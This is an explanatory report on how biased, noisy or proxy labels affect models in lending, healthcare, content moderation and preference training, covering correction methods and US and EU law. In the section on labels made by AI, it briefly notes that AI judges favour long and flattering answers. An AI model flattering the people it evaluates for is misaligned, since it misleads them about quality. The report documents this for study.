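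In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage records to compare traditional statistical models with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the newer methods. Using a simplified model of the credit market, they estimated that more accurate predictions would probably increase approvals in every group but could raise average loan prices for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

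A more accurate model can raise one group's average borrowing costs even when none of its labels are wrong. Suppose an older model gives every borrower in two groups a 5% risk of default, so they all pay the same rate. A new model correctly separates borrowers with a 2% risk from those with an 8% risk. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have the lower risk, the average estimate falls to 4.4% for A and rises to 5.6% for B. Many people in B get cheaper loans, but the group pays more on average. Whether this counts as harm depends partly on why more people in B have the higher risk, and repayment records don't include the reasons.

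The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Replacing a loan officer with an algorithm may remove some prejudice, while replacing a simple algorithm with a better one may still widen the gap between what different groups pay.

### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case is a closer example of a credit model that learned from human judgement. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and failed to test them for disparate impact. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

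The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes two ways in which human decisions allegedly entered Earnest's models. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default. These were judgements about the model's inputs, not labels. A second model, for new student loans, was allegedly designed at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. If so, those decisions served as its labels.

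Underwriters had a lot of discretion in those earlier decisions. Until 2018, they could in practice override the model's recommendation on both approval and price, with no written policy on when to do so. For example, they could give better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. The attorney general thus alleged both inconsistency that looked random and habits that could favour certain kinds of applicant. But the settlement does not measure how much of either the second model learned.

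The more specific allegation of racial harm concerns the Cohort Default Rate, which the refinancing model used as an input until September 2017. This is the average default rate among borrowers from a particular college or university, so an applicant could lose points because other people from the same institution had failed to repay. According to the attorney general, this affected approvals and loan terms, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to be penalised than white ones. The settlement includes no figures for the difference. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card.

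Some of the reasons Earnest recorded for rejecting applicants were also allegedly wrong. Employees chose from a menu that did not include every reason, so they sometimes picked a different one. When software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had rejected the applicant. A model trained on those reasons as labels would learn some false explanations.

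Earnest must now test its underwriting models every year for unfair effects. It must also keep records of the data used to train them and of each application's inputs, prediction and outcome. But it can record repayment only for loans it approved and applicants accepted, so any model trained on the new records will still learn from selective labels.

### Disparate impact in US lending law

Thin credit files and selective labels can harm a group even if nobody intends it. Legal challenges to such harm depend largely on disparate impact, the theory at issue in the Workday case. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule removing the theory from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB says the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.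 Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

On 29 October the National Urban League and a group representing community developers in Massachusetts sued over the rule change (Rouzer 2026: *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

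Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law, as the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Memo to Members* recounts. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed deleting its regulations on such claims and leaving interpretation to the courts. The proposal was not final in August, and deleting the regulations would not overturn the 2015 ruling.

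Some states are moving the other way. In September, 14 state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

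The Earnest settlement relied on both federal and state law. Massachusetts treated the unequal effect of the Cohort Default Rate as a breach of the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a reading the CFPB now rejects. The state also alleged that using the rate was an unfair practice under its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB's rule does not change.

### Spending in place of medical need

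Repayment is close to what a lender wants to predict, but a widely used algorithm in US healthcare had a label that was further from its purpose. Health systems used it to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, but it predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness.

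This happened because Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on white patients with the same needs. An algorithm that uses predicted spending to measure illness will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if it predicts spending accurately. Spending is a proxy label, and it can mislead even if every bill is correct and no annotator made a judgement. The resulting error is group-dependent because spending relates to need differently for Black and white patients.

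A modest difference in spending can greatly affect who gets help if a programme accepts only patients with very high scores. Suppose groups A and B are equally ill, but average spending is $10,000 a year on patients in A and $8,000 on those in B. Suppose also that costs follow an exponential distribution, in which most patients cost little and a few cost a great deal. The share of a group whose costs exceed some cutoff is then

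share = e^(−cutoff / average cost)

With a cutoff of $10,000, a perfect prediction of costs would select 37% of patients in group A and 29% in group B for help. With a cutoff of $35,000, it would select 3.0% of A and 1.3% of B, so patients in B would be less than half as likely to get help, although spending on them is only 20% lower. A patient in B has to be 25% sicker than one in A to reach the same score.

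Black patients made up 17.7% of those receiving extra help, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. The estimate is a calculation, not the result of trying a new algorithm on patients. The biased scores came from an algorithm in use, which makes this stronger evidence of harm than a laboratory test.

One remedy is to train the algorithm to predict illness, which in the example would lead it to select the same share of each group. But a developer still has to decide how to measure illness, and another proxy could bring back part of the problem. If the new label counted recorded diagnoses, people who seldom see a doctor would appear healthier than they are.

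### Eleven consultants and their models

Doctors' judgements can also serve as labels, and experienced doctors often disagree. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, tested how this disagreement affects models. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 cases on a five-point scale, from A for a relatively stable patient to E for severe instability. The consultants saw six facts about each patient, including heart rate, blood pressure and doses of two drugs.

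The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels, then applied all 11 to 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. Half the records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01, slightly worse than chance, to only 0.48. Other common types of model gave comparable results, so the choice of method does not explain the disagreement.

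Some of the models clearly learned their consultant's habits. Models could reproduce the labels of consultants 2 and 8 fairly easily, which suggests that each consultant followed consistent rules. But the two consultants used the scale differently, and so did their models.

| | Middle category (C) | Most severe category (E) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultant 2's labels | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Consultant 2's model | 1.4% | 11.2% |
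| Consultant 8's labels | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Consultant 8's model | 12.5% | 1.5% |

The disagreement looks more like systematic differences in judgement than random slips, but no consultant labelled any case twice, so the study cannot fully separate the two. It also did not compare groups of patients, so it provides no evidence of discrimination. The researchers measured disagreement on past records, and nobody used the models to treat patients.

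If a hospital used such a model, a patient's assessment could depend on which consultant had labelled the training data. One consultant's model classified particularly few patients as ready to leave, while two others classified particularly many. Agreement was lower on patients who later left alive (0.174) than on those who died (0.267). Both figures rose, to 0.294 and 0.579, in a further test that combined readings from five hours and used less extreme cutoffs. The disagreement may therefore be smaller when a model uses readings taken over time, as doctors do.

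Combining all the consultants' labels by majority vote did not help much, and a model trained on the combined labels had an F1 score of 0.254 on the outside records. The score rose to 0.438 when the researchers included only consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well. They recommend checking how reproducible each consultant's labels are before taking a vote. However, a model can also reproduce a doctor's labels well when the doctor follows simple rules that are wrong. Two of the three consultants with the most reproducible labels also had the models that predicted discharge most often. This may have given them an advantage, because half the patients in the test were discharged alive.

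The low scores have other explanations too. Sixty cases are very few for learning five categories, and some consultants hardly used the most severe one. The consultants had also judged how ill patients were, whereas the test counted A as correct only for patients about to leave and E only for those about to die, and a severely ill patient can still recover. The study is therefore good evidence that consultants' differences can carry over into models, but a poor guide to how accurate a well-trained clinical model would be.

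### Disagreement in other specialties

Medical experts also disagree outside intensive care. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite studies with chance-corrected agreement of 0.34 among pathologists examining breast lesions, 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.38 among experts reading brain-wave recordings. Agreement was only 0.085 among annotators looking for signs of pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. Some of these disagreements may come from missing information or vague disease definitions rather than mistakes.

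Training may reduce disagreement on narrower tasks. A 2025 study, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, examined how well people and an AI recognised maceration, in which skin around a wound softens from too much moisture. The people's judgements varied, but those who were self-confident and had a high level of relevant training agreed with each other more. The Glasgow consultants were all highly experienced and still disagreed, perhaps because rating a patient's overall condition requires weighing several signs.

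In the wound study, the AI did much better than the least accurate people. This may be because it learned from a single source of labels, while each person relied on their own education and experience. According to the study, less experienced staff could benefit most from such a tool but are also the most likely to accept its mistakes.

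## Finding and correcting bad labels

Developers can use Cleanlab, the program that Pan and colleagues ran on preference data, to look for wrong labels without rechecking a whole dataset. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe Cleanlab's method in *Confident Learning*.

### Confident learning

Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 posts, 400 as "offensive" and 600 as "harmless". The developer splits the posts into five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four. Every prediction therefore comes from a model that did not train on that post. A model that had trained on a mislabelled post could memorise the wrong label and then predict it.

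Each class then gets its own threshold, the average probability the model gives that class among posts with that label. Suppose the thresholds are 70% for "offensive" and 90% for "harmless". A post labelled "offensive" counts as a probable error if the model gives "harmless" a probability of at least 90%. A probability of 80% would not be enough, because the model gives "harmless" an average of 90% on posts with that label.

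The method counts the posts that reach a threshold, then scales the counts up to match the number of labels in each class. This gives an estimated table of given labels against true ones.

| Given label | Truly offensive | Truly harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive | 360 | 40 |
| Harmless | 30 | 570 |

In this example, about 70 labels are wrong. The developer ranks the posts by how much higher the model scores another label than the given one, then either sends the top 70 to human reviewers or removes them and retrains the model.

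In Northcutt and colleagues' study of ten test sets, reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged labels as errors, but the share ranged from 15% in MNIST to 90% in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. The false alarms included a photograph of a runway taken from inside an aeroplane, an unusual but correct example of its class. Deleting flagged items without review can therefore remove the rare cases that are most useful for training. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised.

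The method assumes that errors depend only on the true class, as when annotators confuse tigers with cheetahs. It fails if most annotators share a bias about a particular kind of post. Suppose they label as "offensive" 90% of the harmless posts that contain a certain dialect phrase. The model learns to do the same, so the labels that conflict with its predictions are the 10% that were correct. If a developer deleted those automatically, all the remaining harmless posts with that phrase would be labelled "offensive".

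Cleaning the test set is worthwhile even when the training set is too big to check. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, but matched the corrected labels less often. A developer who relies on the original labels may therefore choose the worse model.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often annotators make each kind of mistake can allow for the mistakes without finding them. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, start from a table of the probability that each true class receives each label. In the earlier example of annotators who missed 30% of offensive posts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, 46% of the borderline posts were labelled "offensive" although 60% were. The correction reverses that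 calculation:

true share = (0.46 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.60

One version of the method applies the table to the model's predictions during training. If the model estimates 60%, the table converts this to a prediction of 46% "offensive" labels, which fits the data. Another version changes the loss, the measure of mismatch between prediction and label that training tries to reduce. The first version worked better in tests. Estimating the error rates was the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

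Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the second version to preference labels. If raters' choices are flipped at random with probability e, then

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the pair as labelled − e × loss on the swapped pair] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a model gives the better of two answers a 67% chance of winning. Its loss is 0.4 if the label is right and 1.1 if the label is flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected losses are 0.17 for a right label and 1.33 for a flipped one. These average 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 1.33 = 0.4, the same loss as with perfect labels.

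Dividing by 1 − 2e becomes a problem as the flip rate, e, approaches one half. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved an upper bound on the trained model's error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e). This factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20%, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. The bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a factor of 5 takes 25 times as much data. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer is better.

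The corrected loss can also fall below zero, as *SIGUA* (2018) points out for the general method. If the model in the example became 95% sure of the labelled answer, the loss would be −0.93, and it would keep falling as the model became more certain. Training can therefore reward a flexible network for extreme confidence in every label, including the wrong ones.

### When the rate is unknown or the errors have a pattern

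Developers seldom know the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite a usual range of 20% to 40% for preference data and warn that a badly chosen setting can do worse than no correction. In one of their tests, a reward model picked one of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's usual answer. The correction raised the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the picked answer from 54.3% to 63.9% when the reward model was built on Qwen-3-8B, but lowered it from 68.9% to 63.6% on Llama-3.1-8B.

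Their own loss needs only an upper limit on the flip rate, and it scored 64.6% and 72.5% in the same test. But its proof assumes every comparison has one right answer. If 30% of raters sincerely prefer the shorter of two answers and the developer sets the limit at 30%, training treats their preference as noise.

Even knowing the true flip rate may not be enough to correct for bad labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped some labels in a public dataset and trained a small language model on the altered data with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows how often a judge model preferred that model's answers to those of a model trained without the flips, so 50% means equally good.

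| Labels flipped | No correction | Correction with the true rate | Separate weight for each comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The last column is Luo's method, which gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. At most half of the comparisons it flagged had been flipped, so its success does not show that it reliably found the flipped labels. A rival method did equally well overall while correcting flipped and unflipped comparisons alike. Both methods also beat ordinary training when no labels had been flipped, so part of the gain probably came from something other than correcting flipped labels.

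Luo and colleagues also proved that one rater's choice is weak evidence of whether a label is flipped. Suppose careful raters would prefer one answer 73% of the time, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even someone who knew that percentage exactly would misjudge whether the label was flipped in 27% of such cases.

Random flips are easier to correct than flips that follow a pattern. When Luo and colleagues simulated flips that depended on an irrelevant feature, correcting for the overall flip rate did not bring the direction of the learned preferences any closer to the true one. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a method designed for noisy preferences did worse than ordinary training once flips favouring shorter answers affected 20% of labels or more. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes using features of the answers to estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison,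 but this depends on choosing features that predict the flips.

Correcting labels with a single error rate can even widen a gap between groups. Suppose 40% of each group's posts are offensive, and annotators catch all of them but also wrongly flag 10% of group A's harmless posts and 30% of group B's. They then label 46% of A's posts and 58% of B's "offensive". Correcting both figures with the average error rate of 20% gives 32.5% and 47.5%. These average to the correct 40%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 12 percentage points to 15.

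### Why the labels alone cannot settle it

The developer in this example sees only the 46% and the 58%. The difference could arise because annotators made more mistakes on group B's posts, or because those posts really were more offensive and every label was correct. More labels from the same annotators would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Some methods estimate error rates from noisy labels by adding an assumption. Patrini and colleagues assume that each class has some examples that certainly belong to it, so any other label on those examples must be a mistake. This would help if the developer could be sure that certain posts by group B were harmless, but they cannot be sure of that from the biased labels.

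Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens when developers overlook label bias. They used US census records that show whether people earned over $50,000 a year, as about a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. To simulate a fairer target, such as deserved income, they switched the labels of randomly chosen women to "high" until the two rates matched. They then trained models on the original labels, adding up to 200 examples one at a time.

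One strategy was to choose each new example partly to reduce the measured gap between the sexes. The model was more accurate for women when judged by the original labels, and the gap shrank as data accumulated, but under the adjusted labels it was less accurate for women and the gap grew. For example, a model that predicts "low" for every woman matches 90% of the original labels but only about 67% of the adjusted ones. A program that used the original labels to decide which group needed more data would therefore concentrate on men.

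Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,471 tweets. With more data, the model looked fairer to writers of African American English (AAE), but its accuracy for them fell further behind. In both experiments, the strategy that looked fairest of the five they tried could be the least fair. They deliberately made the tweet experiment a worst case by using the label from whichever annotator was most biased against AAE. The experiment's reference labels are also doubtful, because they came from the collection of 25,000 tweets in which annotators had called nearly all AAE tweets offensive or hateful.

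Fairness constraints, which require a model to treat groups equally by some measure, can still help. One worked in the earlier example of applicants from groups A and B because the annotators had wrongly rejected only one group's applicants, and not too many of them. A developer would have to learn both facts about the errors from another source.

### Information from outside the labels

An expert audit can estimate the missing error rates. Suppose experts recheck a random sample of posts from each group. Each sample includes 200 harmless posts, and the experts find that annotators had wrongly flagged 10% of these in group A and 30% in group B. The margins of error are about 4 and 6 percentage points, small enough to show that the two rates differ. Correcting each group's figures with its own error rate then gives the true 40% for both. The sample must be random because a model that has learned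 the bias would not pick out the right posts for review. The experts must also have knowledge the annotators lacked, such as how people use the dialect.

Verified outcomes can replace opinions as labels in some fields. A lender can compare underwriters' judgements with later repayment, and a hospital can compare a diagnosis with a biopsy. But outcomes are often selective labels, known only for the people who were given the loan or the biopsy, and some outcomes, such as supervisors' ratings, also reflect prejudice.

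Randomised decisions address selection bias by revealing outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. Cowgill's automatic interviews did this for job applicants whom recruiters would have rejected. A lender could do the same by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally turn down, though it would lose money on some of the loans. In medicine, withholding treatment at random to check a label would often be unethical.

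Researchers can also use randomisation to test annotators directly. As in the audits of hiring models, they can attach different names to the same message, or write it in two dialects, and compare the labels. This works even if nobody knows the correct label.

### Collecting better labels

Clearer instructions can greatly increase agreement between annotators, as the detailed criteria did in Röttger's experiment. But they can also make every annotator repeat the same mistake, as might happen with a rule that all profanity is offensive.

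Having several people label the same item reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. Repeated labels are most useful for unusual items, where a model has few similar examples to outweigh a mistake, and for preference data, where a single choice gives little information. Labelling everything three times is not always the best use of a budget, because the money could be spent on new examples instead.

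The evidence for recruiting a more diverse group of annotators is weaker than the popularity of the practice suggests. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed judgements of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. Annotators' demographic characteristics accounted for about 8% of the variation, and the content of the tweets accounted for much more. Demographics could still make a large difference on a few posts, such as those in a dialect that few annotators know, but a majority vote would usually discard those annotators' better judgement.

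Some developers therefore train models to predict each annotator's label instead of the majority label. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) compared three approaches on two datasets, each with more than 2,000 annotators. The table gives F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' labels.

| What the model learns from | Hate speech | Toxic comments |
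| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Each annotator's labels, with a separate output for each | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Each annotator's labels and combined background details | 0.725 | 0.645 |

A model trained on majority labels is at a disadvantage in this test because it predicts the same label for every annotator. A model with a separate output for each annotator needs many labels from each person, and many annotators had supplied only about 20. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that this is why an earlier study of the toxicity data found no benefit from background details.

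The benefit of using annotators' backgrounds also depends on the task. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025), a model that did this performed especially well on three datasets with a lot of disagreement. It did worse than a rival on judgements of chatbot safety, where annotators' backgrounds predicted little about their answers.

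A model that accurately predicts annotators' labels also reproduces their mistakes and prejudices. Someone still has to decide whose judgement counts. In one system, Jury Learning, the developer chooses the make-up of a simulated jury, which at least makes that decision explicit.

### Labels made by AI

Language models can label far more data than a project could afford to have people label, but they have biases too. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour long and flattering answers. Using several models may not help much, since they often make the same errors. Having people check the models' labels also has limits, because people accept many wrong ones.

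A model also cannot easily replace a missing group of annotators. Mohammadi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o and Llama models to answer as people of a particular age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. These instructions often failed to bring the models' labels closer to human ones, and sometimes made them worse. In the study by Xu and colleagues, simulated annotators agreed only moderately with real ones.

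A small set of human labels can correct a large set of AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 comparisons. On 500 comparisons that people also judged, the AI chose the longer answer 71% of the time and people chose it 58% of the time. The AI's rate is 13 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 57%. Training methods apply the same kind of correction to each update of the model.

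This removes the AI's average bias, but the result is still imprecise if there are few human labels, however many AI labels the developer adds. Frankel and colleagues accept a little bias in return for more precision. In the simplest case, with unlimited AI labels, the best weight for the human labels is

weight = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI's bias, n is the number of human labels in each training step, and S measures how much those labels vary in ways the AI labels do not predict. The weight is close to 1 if the AI is badly biased and close to 0 if it is nearly unbiased.

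All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the raters themselves prefer flattery, the corrections will shift the AI's labels towards that preference. Subtracting a penalty for sycophancy avoids that assumption, but the developer has to choose the size of the penalty.

### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to do some of this work. They must manage how they prepare data, including annotation and labelling, and state what they assume the data measure. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Under strict conditions, the Act allows developers to use sensitive information such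 as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Auditors need such information to identify the groups they compare.

These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
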